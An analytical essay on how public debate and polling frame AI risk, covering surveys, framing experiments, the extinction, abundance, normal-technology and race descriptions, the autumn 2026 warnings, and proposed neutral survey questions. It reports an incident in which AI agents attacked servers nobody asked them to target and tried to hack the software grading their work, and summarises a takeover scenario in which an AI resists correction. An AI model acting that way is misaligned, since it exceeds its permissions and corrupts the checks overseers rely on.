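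The October Ipsos survey asked about the size of the risk, and 33% said the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction. If Quinnipiac's respondents had answered that question the same way, at least 40% of them would have been concerned about AI and human survival without calling the risk high. Calling the risk "high" doesn't imply a particular probability either, because plenty of people would call a 5% chance of extinction high even though a 5% chance of rain is low.

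YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, while 34% chose climate change and 26% a pandemic. Like the question about researchers' main worry, this question ranks dangers without showing how likely people think any of them is.

People also answer very differently about extinction than about milder outcomes. In the Ipsos survey, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 29 points more than saw a high risk of extinction. This dependence is less drastic than the "permanent and severe disempowerment" in the expert survey by AI Impacts. Still, the gap suggests that when one question covers both extinction and disempowerment, answers could depend a lot on which one people have in mind. Most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people,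 according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, but "harm" could mean anything from a wrong prescription to a massacre.

Ipsos asked whether each harm was a "high risk" and whether each benefit had a "big chance" of happening. Only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction. People may call a risk high because the outcome would be terrible, while "big chance" refers only to likelihood, so the similar figures don't show that Americans find the two about equally likely.

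### One area of life at a time

Pollsters can avoid asking for an overall verdict by asking about one area of life at a time. In October, Pew asked 5,273 adults how AI would affect different parts of American life over the next 20 years (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). The share who expected a negative effect had risen sharply for the environment and school education, mainly because young adults had become more worried. Bonk (2026), in *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds*, adds that people were especially wary of AI's effects on news and human relationships.

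People are more hopeful about other areas. In an international survey by Ipsos (2025), 38% expected AI to improve their health and 13% expected it to make their health worse. 54% expected AI to help them get things done faster, and 10% expected tasks to take longer. A pollster who asked only about health and saving time would find the public optimistic and miss its pessimism about news and friendship. Averaging the answers across all areas wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to decide which areas to include and how much each one counts.

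Asking about the speed of AI development may not show whether people think AI will be good or bad. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of Americans chose "too fast" in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. People who think AI is bad will probably choose this answer, but so may people who think it will be good as long as schools and laws have time to adjust. The CBS poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a view that fits both groups.

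### Beyond the United States

Polls from other countries often use statements too, and some of these are worded in AI's favour. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, reported in Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, 49% agreed that AI's potential benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs. This doesn't show that the rest of the world is more hopeful than the US, where 52% called AI bad for humanity, because the international statement weighs AI's benefits only against environmental costs. A person could agree with it and still think that lost jobs or lost control make AI bad for humanity. Acquiescence would also raise both figures, making Americans look more pessimistic and the other countries more optimistic.

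In the same survey, 54% said that products using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, but this doesn't show whether they welcomed the change. A British poll of 2,189 adults by Ipsos (2025) has a similar problem. In that poll, 56% agreed that the advance of AI threatens the current structure of society. The word "threatens" makes this sound like a fear, and for most people it probably was, but someone who thinks the current structure is unjust could agree and look forward to the change.

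To compare countries properly, a pollster would have to ask the same balanced question everywhere. Even then, translation could change how strong a word like "concerned" sounds, and people in some countries may agree with statements more readily than people in others.

### Two experiments on what people read

All of these comparisons are limited because the polls differ in several ways at once. Two experiments from 2026 instead gave randomly chosen groups different material to read, then asked every group about the same topics.

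The first study, *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026), was about robots that work alongside people in factories. The researchers recruited 1,151 people in Germany, chosen to match the working population by age and gender. Each person read one of six short, made-up newspaper articles. The articles covered safety, job security or workers' autonomy, with a positive and a negative version of each. One safety article predicted that serious injuries would fall by 30%, and the other that they would rise by 30%. Participants then rated such robots in general. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

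| | After a positive article | After a negative article | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 61.4 | 55.8 | 0.31 |
| Perceived benefits | 64.8 | 62.8 | 0.11 |
| Overall value | 60.0 | 56.8 | 0.16 |

The paper labels the first row "risks", but its description of the results makes sense only if higher scores mean that people saw less risk.

These effects are small. If we picked one reader of a positive article and one reader of a negative article at random, the first would see the robots as safer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the articles had made no difference. Readers noticed the slant and rated the negative articles as far more frightening, but their view of the robots changed much less.

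The two versions also made opposite claims about the facts. A reader told that injuries will rise has a good reason to think robots are less safe, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem described identical outcomes in different words. The experiment therefore shows how much one slanted article can move opinion, but it doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

Brauner and colleagues also report that negative articles led readers to give benefits less weight the more risk they saw. This finding is less secure because the paper's tables give risk a negative coefficient but a positive test statistic, and the two should have the same sign. If the researchers reversed the scale for one number and not for others, the effect could be the opposite of the one reported.

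The second experiment came closer to changing only the words. Critics of AI coverage often complain about language that makes software sound like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' opinions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy, to make two versions of each, one with human-like language and one with neutral language. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

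The final sample was 815 Americans from an online panel. They answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, and answered questions again. The researchers measured 13 opinions, including whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and whether its effect on society was positive or negative.

The researchers analysed the changes with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike ordinary significance tests, Bayes factors can provide evidence that there is no effect, rather than just fail to find one. With both technologies combined, the data favoured "no effect" for 12 of the 13 opinions. The result was inconclusive for the other opinion, whether AI would become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the researchers found weak evidence of an effect on that opinion, evidence against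 an effect on seven others, and no clear result for the remaining five.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles that mainly warned of catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less faith in safety testing. The data fitted a real shift in the first of these views about 147,000 times better than no shift, which is a measure of how strong the evidence is, not how far opinions moved. The articles had no clear effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI.

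Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to what a text says than to its style. They also note that people encounter human-like descriptions of AI for years rather than for half an hour, so small effects could build up. The shift in the group that read the warnings may also have been partly artificial. Those readers answered the question about AI's effect on society just before and just after reading alarming articles, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

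## Do the usual ways of describing AI tilt the debate?

People who debate AI in public usually describe it as a threat to human survival, a source of abundance, a normal technology, or a race between countries. A speaker can use any of these descriptions without saying anything false and still favour one answer by drawing listeners' attention to some facts over others.

Many speakers combine the usual ways of describing AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years. In the same essay, he warns that people could lose control of AI and worries about leaving it to authoritarian powers.

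### A threat to survival

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known extinction scenario in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People struggle to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. Whatever goal the system ends up with, it has reason to keep itself running and gather resources. If it can improve itself, it may soon become far more capable than humans. When people notice that its goal is wrong and try to correct it, it may resist successfully.

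Each step is open to dispute. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep humanity alive, at least until machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might get what it needs by manipulating people and markets. Their reply assumes the AI would be enormously capable, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

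People who describe AI as a threat to survival concentrate on the worst outcome and how to prevent it. In a typical calculation, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The calculation leaves out the people AI might cure. This omission is reasonable when deciding whether to do safety research, which needn't delay any cures, but it means the calculation can't show whether AI will be good overall.

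### A source of abundance

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Stories like these make the harm of delay vivid. Company leaders, investors and effective accelerationists describe AI as a source of abundance. So does the entrepreneur Stephen Messer, who promises in *The death of humanity* (2026) "the most magical stretch of history" any generation has lived through.

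Describing AI's future as one of "abundance" assumes that AI will do what people want and that its benefits will reach most of them. The word refers to how much there is, not who gets it, so someone can accept every forecast about medicine and growth and still ask who will own the machines, or whether patients will be able to afford the cures.

Both abundance and extinction depend on AI becoming extraordinarily powerful. The science writer Philip Ball remarks in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the distinction between "boosters" and "doomers" is less clear than it seems. A debate between the two mostly leaves out people who doubt that AI will become that powerful.

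### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take that third position in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI, and that its effects will probably take decades to spread because organisations change slowly and adopt new tools cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They favour making society more resilient to accidents and misuse over drastic measures aimed at superintelligence.

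This description draws attention to employers, hospitals, regulators and courts, which the other descriptions tend to leave out. It assumes the past is a good guide. The word "normal" sounds reassuring, although some normal technologies have done great harm.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in 2025 that AI could transform AI research inside a few companies without first spreading through the rest of the economy. Members of the two camps later published a joint statement agreeing that AI would not remain a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed a strong enough form of general AI. They still disagreed about whether that would happen.

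Events in 2026 support parts of both views. Messer cites an American unemployment rate that has stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% since the start of 2025, and a March 2026 paper in which Anthropic's economists found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. Both fit the prediction of slow effects. But Amodei reports that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. These findings are compatible because the first is about the economy and the second is about what happens inside AI companies.

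Slow adoption also protects people from only some dangers. A hospital can test an AI system before using it, but systems it doesn't use can still attack it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

### A race between countries

Anthropic uses the fourth description in a policy paper on the United States and China in 2028, writing that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". American officials use it too. According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), Vice President JD Vance wants rules that address AI's risks while keeping the United States ahead of China.

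Describing AI development as a race between countries assumes that the first to build very capable systems will gain a lasting advantage and be able to control what it has built. This makes chips, export controls and the size of the lead seem like the most important issues. It also makes it easy to forget that both countries could lose if neither can control the systems, or that both could benefit from the same cure for cancer. People who accept this description will tend to compare building AI with letting a worse rival build it first, which favours building quickly.

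The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises an earlier essay by Amodei, from June 2026, for describing cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies closed to autocracies. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei expects AI to bring "unimaginable power" and to make surveillance and drone armies far more dangerous, yet treats Chinese progress as a reason for his own company to help the United States. He would presumably answer that such power is worse in an autocracy's hands. Calling AI development a race doesn't settle whether that justifies speed, which depends on how much speed adds to the risk of losing control.

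The belief that others are racing can also cause a race. Each government might prefer that both slow down, but speed up because it expects the other to cheat. China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July that AI must not evade human control, according to the Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). His warning doesn't prove China would keep an agreement, but people who think only of a race may overlook statements like it.

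In the Hugging Face incident, the same facts can fit all four descriptions. Amodei says that a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Veiga adds that some observers noted that people had disabled some of the safeguards.

| Description | How someone might interpret the incident | What they might recommend |
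|---|---|---|
| Threat to survival | Agents already do dangerous things that nobody wants | Slow down until researchers can control them |
| Source of abundance | An early fault did little damage | Fix it without delaying the cures |
| Normal technology | A company tested risky software carelessly | Improve security and accident reporting |
| Race between countries | A rival may soon have agents that can do this | Build better ones first |

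### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have objected to the first description for years. In the 2022 interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert said that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today.

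Richards and colleagues argue in more detail that making the risk of extinction a global priority would leave less legislation, money and attention for surveillance, biased decisions, job losses and manipulation. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, funders have limited money, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing. Policies meant to prevent extinction could also make present harms worse. Restrictions on publishing AI models might make sense for preventing a rogue superintelligence, but they could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop, and they think most people who warn about it are sincere.

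Part of this argument depends on extinction being very unlikely. People who make it compare extinction with an asteroid strike, which gets little funding because it is improbable. Calling the risk a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than other problems. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could agree that time and money are limited and conclude that extinction deserves more of both than those problems do. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to Nature's editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

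Richards and colleagues also claim that attention to extinction may weaken work on present harms, but that "the converse is not true". If attention is limited, though, work on biased hiring software also takes time away from work on controlling superintelligence. Their claim holds only to the extent that work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction, which they believe it does.

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited participants from an online panel and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

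Participants were assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

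As expected, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines will lower ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines when first measured | Effect in the third experiment |
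|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six effects is negative, a drop of 0.42. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, they corrected for the chance that some would appear true by luck. After the correction, the drop was just short of statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The reported figures for that experiment imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of more than 0.2 is unlikely. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

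This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers ten out of ten, whereas a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

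Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a 2023 analysis that found steady or growing search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations working on it. They concede that some trade-offs may exist.

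These examples show that politicians can work on both kinds of danger, but not how many laws on present harms would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. No study has made that comparison. A researcher could get closer to an answer by tracking how committees and research funders divided their time and money before and after a burst of attention to extinction, such as the one in September 2026.

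Campaigners might do better to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not kept the public mobilised. Several of them work for advocacy groups that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

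### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called their safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure they were under, rather than fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence.

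The estimate changed as journalists repeated it. Veiga attributed a 10% figure to Coxon. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the deadline about six years earlier. Hubinger's estimate was for "within the next decade" (by 2036). The headline may have combined that number with a sentence by Coxon, who had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (by about 2030).

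In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He said that limiting the pace didn't mean halting progress. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him.

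President Trump at first played down the need to rein in AI but accepted some regulation. The next day he called the concerns a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, 2026). Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He also told them not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for rules (Times of Oman, 2026). The headline of Hale (2026), *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, uses the same story for an article about members of Congress who wanted safeguards before the midterm elections. The story gave Vance a reason to distrust the companies' request and the lawmakers a reason to hurry.

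In October Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, went further than Hubinger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for TIME, he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and called for a pause. He said he wasn't claiming precision, only that several basic disagreements were unresolved and would probably stay that way until it was too late. But unresolved disagreements don't by themselves imply a 50% chance. Extinction might require AI to be capable enough, to have dangerous goals and to escape people's efforts to stop it. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the chance of extinction would be 12.5%. Irving could be right about acting before the disagreements are resolved at either figure.

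### Replies to different questions

Several people who seemed to contradict these warnings had answered a different question. Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that he worries more about people using AI to hurt each other. He also disputes the extinction scenario, because he expects a very intelligent AI to value humanity, but someone could share his main worry and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* sets extinction aside and asks why private companies have so much power over the future.

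Ball writes that the real objection to the warnings is to "the framing", not the probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has taught journalists to treat its staff as the experts and technical progress as a law of nature. He may well be right, but the probabilities could still be correct even if reporters asked the wrong people for them.

| Who | Question they mainly answered | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
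| Hubinger, quoted by Stanciuc | How likely is AI to kill everyone within ten years? | More than 10% |
| Amodei | How fast should companies improve AI? | More slowly than now |
| Vance, quoted by Sunil | Why do AI companies want regulation? | It is a "Trojan horse" |
| Messer | Will AI end jobs or humanity soon? | Not this year or next |
| Franzen | Should we fear AI or the people who use it? | Mainly the people |
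| Ball | Who should set the terms of the debate? | Not the AI industry |

Messer's reply comes closest to Hubinger's question, but they have different periods in mind. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 1% a year, so someone who accepted Hubinger's minimum figure would put humanity's chance of surviving this year and next at about 98%. Low unemployment doesn't count against the figure either, because an AI system could become dangerous while most people still had jobs.

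Some of the disagreement was real. Trump used the word "hoax" to deny that the danger exists, and Franzen and Hubinger disagree about how a superintelligence would behave. Better questions wouldn't remove these disputes, but they would make them easier to tell apart from disputes that only seem real.

### What a speaker's motives can show

Messer argues that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous", because the danger makes them important. He says they first predicted mass unemployment, then switched to predicting extinction in late 2023, when the jobs didn't disappear. That history is wrong, since Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control.

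Others suspect commercial motives. A company might exaggerate the power of its product to attract investors, or ask for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in June, three months before Amodei's essay. Amodei admits that people accuse his company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

The same kind of argument can be made against people who dismiss the danger. Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI software to businesses. A vice president at Google, which would have to obey any strict new rules, co-wrote the Noema essay with three other people. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. A motive is not enough to refute a claim, because then all of these people would be wrong, even where they contradict each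 other.

A speaker's motive affects how much we should learn from what they say. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then hears an executive say that it is. If the executive would have said so whether or not it was true, the listener has learned nothing and should stay at 10%. If the executive would give the warning 60% of the time when the danger was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the listener should move to 25%. Even a self-serving warning is evidence that AI is safe only if the executive would be less likely to give it when the danger was real.

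By this reasoning, statements people make against their own interests deserve more weight. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in tobacco and energy usually played down the risks of their products. Coxon, by contrast, gave up a career in the AI industry, and Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most serious problem. Gowers, who works outside the AI companies, agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. All three have other motives, such as loyalty to colleagues who share their fears, and they could be sincere but still be mistaken.

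The same holds in research. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes's announcement of her results, in which she called existential risk "sci-fi doom". She apparently had little sympathy for people who warn of extinction, yet published a finding that helps them. Readers don't have to guess at her motives, because the data are public.

Samrat X and Sharma propose a "fourth camp" of people who think that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. These beliefs are consistent, and holding both suggests that suspicion is more useful for judging what AI companies propose than for judging what AI could do. For example, Amodei says his plan could give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's interests are a good reason to check whether such a plan would also shut out smaller competitors, but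 they aren't evidence of whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

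## How can the question be asked so that neither answer is assumed?

Pollsters and forecasters both publish advice on writing fair questions, and most of it applies to questions about AI. Pollsters need thousands of strangers to understand a question in the same way, while forecasters need people who disagree now to be able to agree later about who was right.

### Tests for a neutral question

Positive and negative answers should match in number and strength. *Question Wording*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, calls a question balanced if it represents both sides equally or offers as many answers on one side as on the other. Sometimes a pollster can do this by adding "or not". Asking people whether they voted or not, for example, makes it clear that "no" is an acceptable answer. A scale of "wonderful", "good", "slightly bad" and "bad" has two answers on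 each side, but it is still unbalanced because the positive ones are stronger. The answers did match in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), where people could call AI's impact on society over the next 20 years very or somewhat positive, very or somewhat negative, or equally both.

Examples and background information need the same balance. The AAPOR guide describes a poll for the tobacco industry about Dan Morales, the Texas attorney general, who was considering suing tobacco companies. The share of respondents who wanted to re-elect him fell from 42% to 21% after they heard statements that highlighted or distorted his views. A pollster who mentioned deepfakes and job losses just before asking about AI might get a similar effect without distorting anything.

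Leaving information out can also bias a question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. The longer version was arguably fairer, because the shorter one mentioned the purpose of the war but not the possible casualties. A question that mentions diseases AI might cure should also mention a danger of similar size, or mention neither.

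The answers should cover every case without overlapping. Pew's question about the next 20 years falls slightly short, because a person who expects AI to change almost nothing has to choose between "equally positive and negative" and "not sure". When answers overlap, adding up their probabilities counts some cases more than once. The three main estimates in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* add up to 88%, almost twice Christiano's 46% for a ruined future, because a takeover that kills most people is counted in all three.

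Each question should ask about one thing. If someone answers "yes" to "Did you vote in the 2004 and 2006 elections?", they may have voted in both or only one. AAPOR solves this by offering "both", "only the first", "only the second" and "neither" as answers. AI Impacts' phrase about extinction or severe disempowerment also combines two outcomes, and people disagree about whether they belong together. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal online poll, about 80% of 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. One participant gave a 15% chance of mass deaths and a 60% chance of disempowerment without them, so that person's p(doom) could be 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts.

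A question should also specify which AI it covers, what to compare it with and over what period. The forecasting website Metaculus recommends checking whether a clairvoyant could give a definite answer, a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a clairvoyant would struggle to answer "Will the US decline as a world power?" The site suggests replacing it with several specific questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. "Will AI be good for humanity?" fails the test because "good" is as vague as "decline", and because the clairvoyant would see only the future that happens, not the one without AI.

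Ordinary words can be ambiguous too. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat or another cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as selling regularly, or as a restaurant, and *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that an arbiter had to decide. *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term, and it is surely harder to define than "restaurant". Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also calls for absolute dates. If Hubinger had written "by September 2036" instead of "within the next decade", a headline writer would have been less likely to turn it into 2030.

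Respondents should be able to say "I don't know" or "it depends". Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" in its questions about AI because most people don't think about the subject much, even though 95% of American adults have heard at least a little about it. A person who says "it depends" has a view, and the pollster should ask what it depends on. Some people will choose these answers to save effort, but forcing them to pick a side would produce opinions they don't hold.

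Nobody can be sure a wording is neutral just by reading it. AI Impacts asked test respondents to explain aloud what they thought each question meant as they took its survey. AAPOR's *Best Practices for Survey Research* recommends testing questions on people similar to those who will take the survey, since a wording that works for machine learning researchers may confuse other people.

The next step is a split-ballot experiment, in which separate groups get different wordings of the question. In a 2005 Pew survey, 51% of one group favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% of another favoured letting doctors "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". A pollster would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. If the answers differ, the experiment shows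 that the wording matters, but it can't show which wording is better, so the pollster should publish both results.

The order of questions also matters. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of Americans who had just been asked about President George W. Bush said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. People who have just considered extinction may judge AI in general more harshly, so it is safer to ask the general question first.

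### Three loaded questions, rewritten

A pollster could rewrite "Will AI destroy humanity?" one fault at a time.

| Wording | What is still wrong |
|---|---|
| Will AI destroy humanity? | The wording mentions only one answer |
| Will AI destroy humanity, or not? | "Destroy" could mean extinction or loss of control |
| Will AI cause human extinction, or not? | There is no date, and people can't express doubt |
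| What is the chance that advanced AI will have caused human extinction by 1 January 2100? | It covers only a disaster |
| The same question, plus: What is the chance that advanced AI will have ended most deaths from disease by 1 January 2100? | The good outcome may not be as good as the bad one is bad |

The date matters a lot. *Stop talking about p(doom)* says in a footnote that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses "p(doom)" for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future. The last fault may be impossible to fix, because people disagree about how bad extinction is. But the second question at least reminds respondents that the technology could have more than one result, and the pollster can reverse the order for half of them.

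"Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks?" compares good things that happen with bad things that might. "Harms" is a better match for "benefits". The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a different pair of words, asking whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk" on a scale from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). Those words match better, since both describe possibilities, but a single scale can't distinguish a person who expects both from one who expects neither. It is better to ask about good and harm separately, then ask for the verdict:

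- Compared with a world where nobody builds advanced AI, how much good will it do people between now and 2050: none, a little, a fair amount or a great deal?
- How much harm will it do them over the same period, on the same scale?
- Taking the good and the harm together, will people be better off, worse off or about the same?

Respondents can also answer "it depends" or "don't know", and half of them should rate the harm first.

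"Should we fear AI?" is harder to rewrite because it could mean whether AI is dangerous, how people feel about it, or what anyone should do. The questions above deal with danger. For feelings, a pollster could ask, "Does AI make you mostly hopeful, mostly worried, both or neither?" For action, they could ask, "Should your government try to slow down the development of advanced AI, speed it up, or leave its pace alone?" Both questions are needed because a calm person might want to slow AI down if the danger seems real but manageable, and a frightened person might want to speed it up to stay ahead of a rival country.

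Yudkowsky has suggested replacing p(doom) with a question about action, namely what "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" would prevent extinction. In an online discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant asked whose policy he meant and why a single policy should be enough, when several partial measures might work together. Another objected that a policy usually lowers the chance of extinction without removing it. The question also assumes that extinction is likely enough to need preventing, so someone who puts the risk near zero can only answer "none".

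### A set of four questions

Separate questions still don't show how one person's views fit together. The four questions below are a new proposal for showing this, and nobody has tried them on respondents yet. Respondents would first read the definition of advanced AI, then assume that someone builds it and that nothing unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid, drives humans extinct before 2100.

1. What is the chance that no humans are alive on 1 January 2100?
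2. What is the chance that humans are alive on that date, but have permanently lost the ability to change or switch off the AI systems that make the most important decisions?
3. How good would the future be if humans lost that ability, and how good would it be if they kept it, compared with a future where nobody builds advanced AI? Whose lives did you count, and how far ahead did you look?
4. How would your answers change if every country let developers release advanced AI only after independent safety tests, and nothing else were different?

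None of the questions uses the word "doom". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls it a "catch-all", and lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction close to Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", although these are estimates of different events.

The probability left over after the first two answers is the chance that humans are alive and have kept control. This includes a world where fifty people rule everyone else through AI, because some humans could still switch the systems off. The pollster should say so, since many respondents would otherwise count that world as lost control. Respondents can still give it a terrible score.

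A score of 0 means a future exactly as good as one without advanced AI, and extinction is fixed at −100. A future scores +100 if the respondent thinks a coin toss between it and extinction would be exactly as good as a future without advanced AI. Scores have no upper limit. Anyone who doesn't think extinction would be worse than a future without advanced AI can't use this scale and should say so.

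Suppose Ruth and Anton answer all four questions.

| | Ruth | Anton |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 18% | 2% |
| Humans are alive but have lost control for good | 2% | 18% |
| Humans are alive and in control | 80% | 80% |
| Value of a future where humans lose control | 0 | −50 |
| Value of a future where humans keep control | +40 | +10 |
| Expected value of advanced AI | +14 | −3 |
| Chance of extinction or lost control with safety tests | 10% | 30% |
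| Expected value with safety tests | +28 | −9 |

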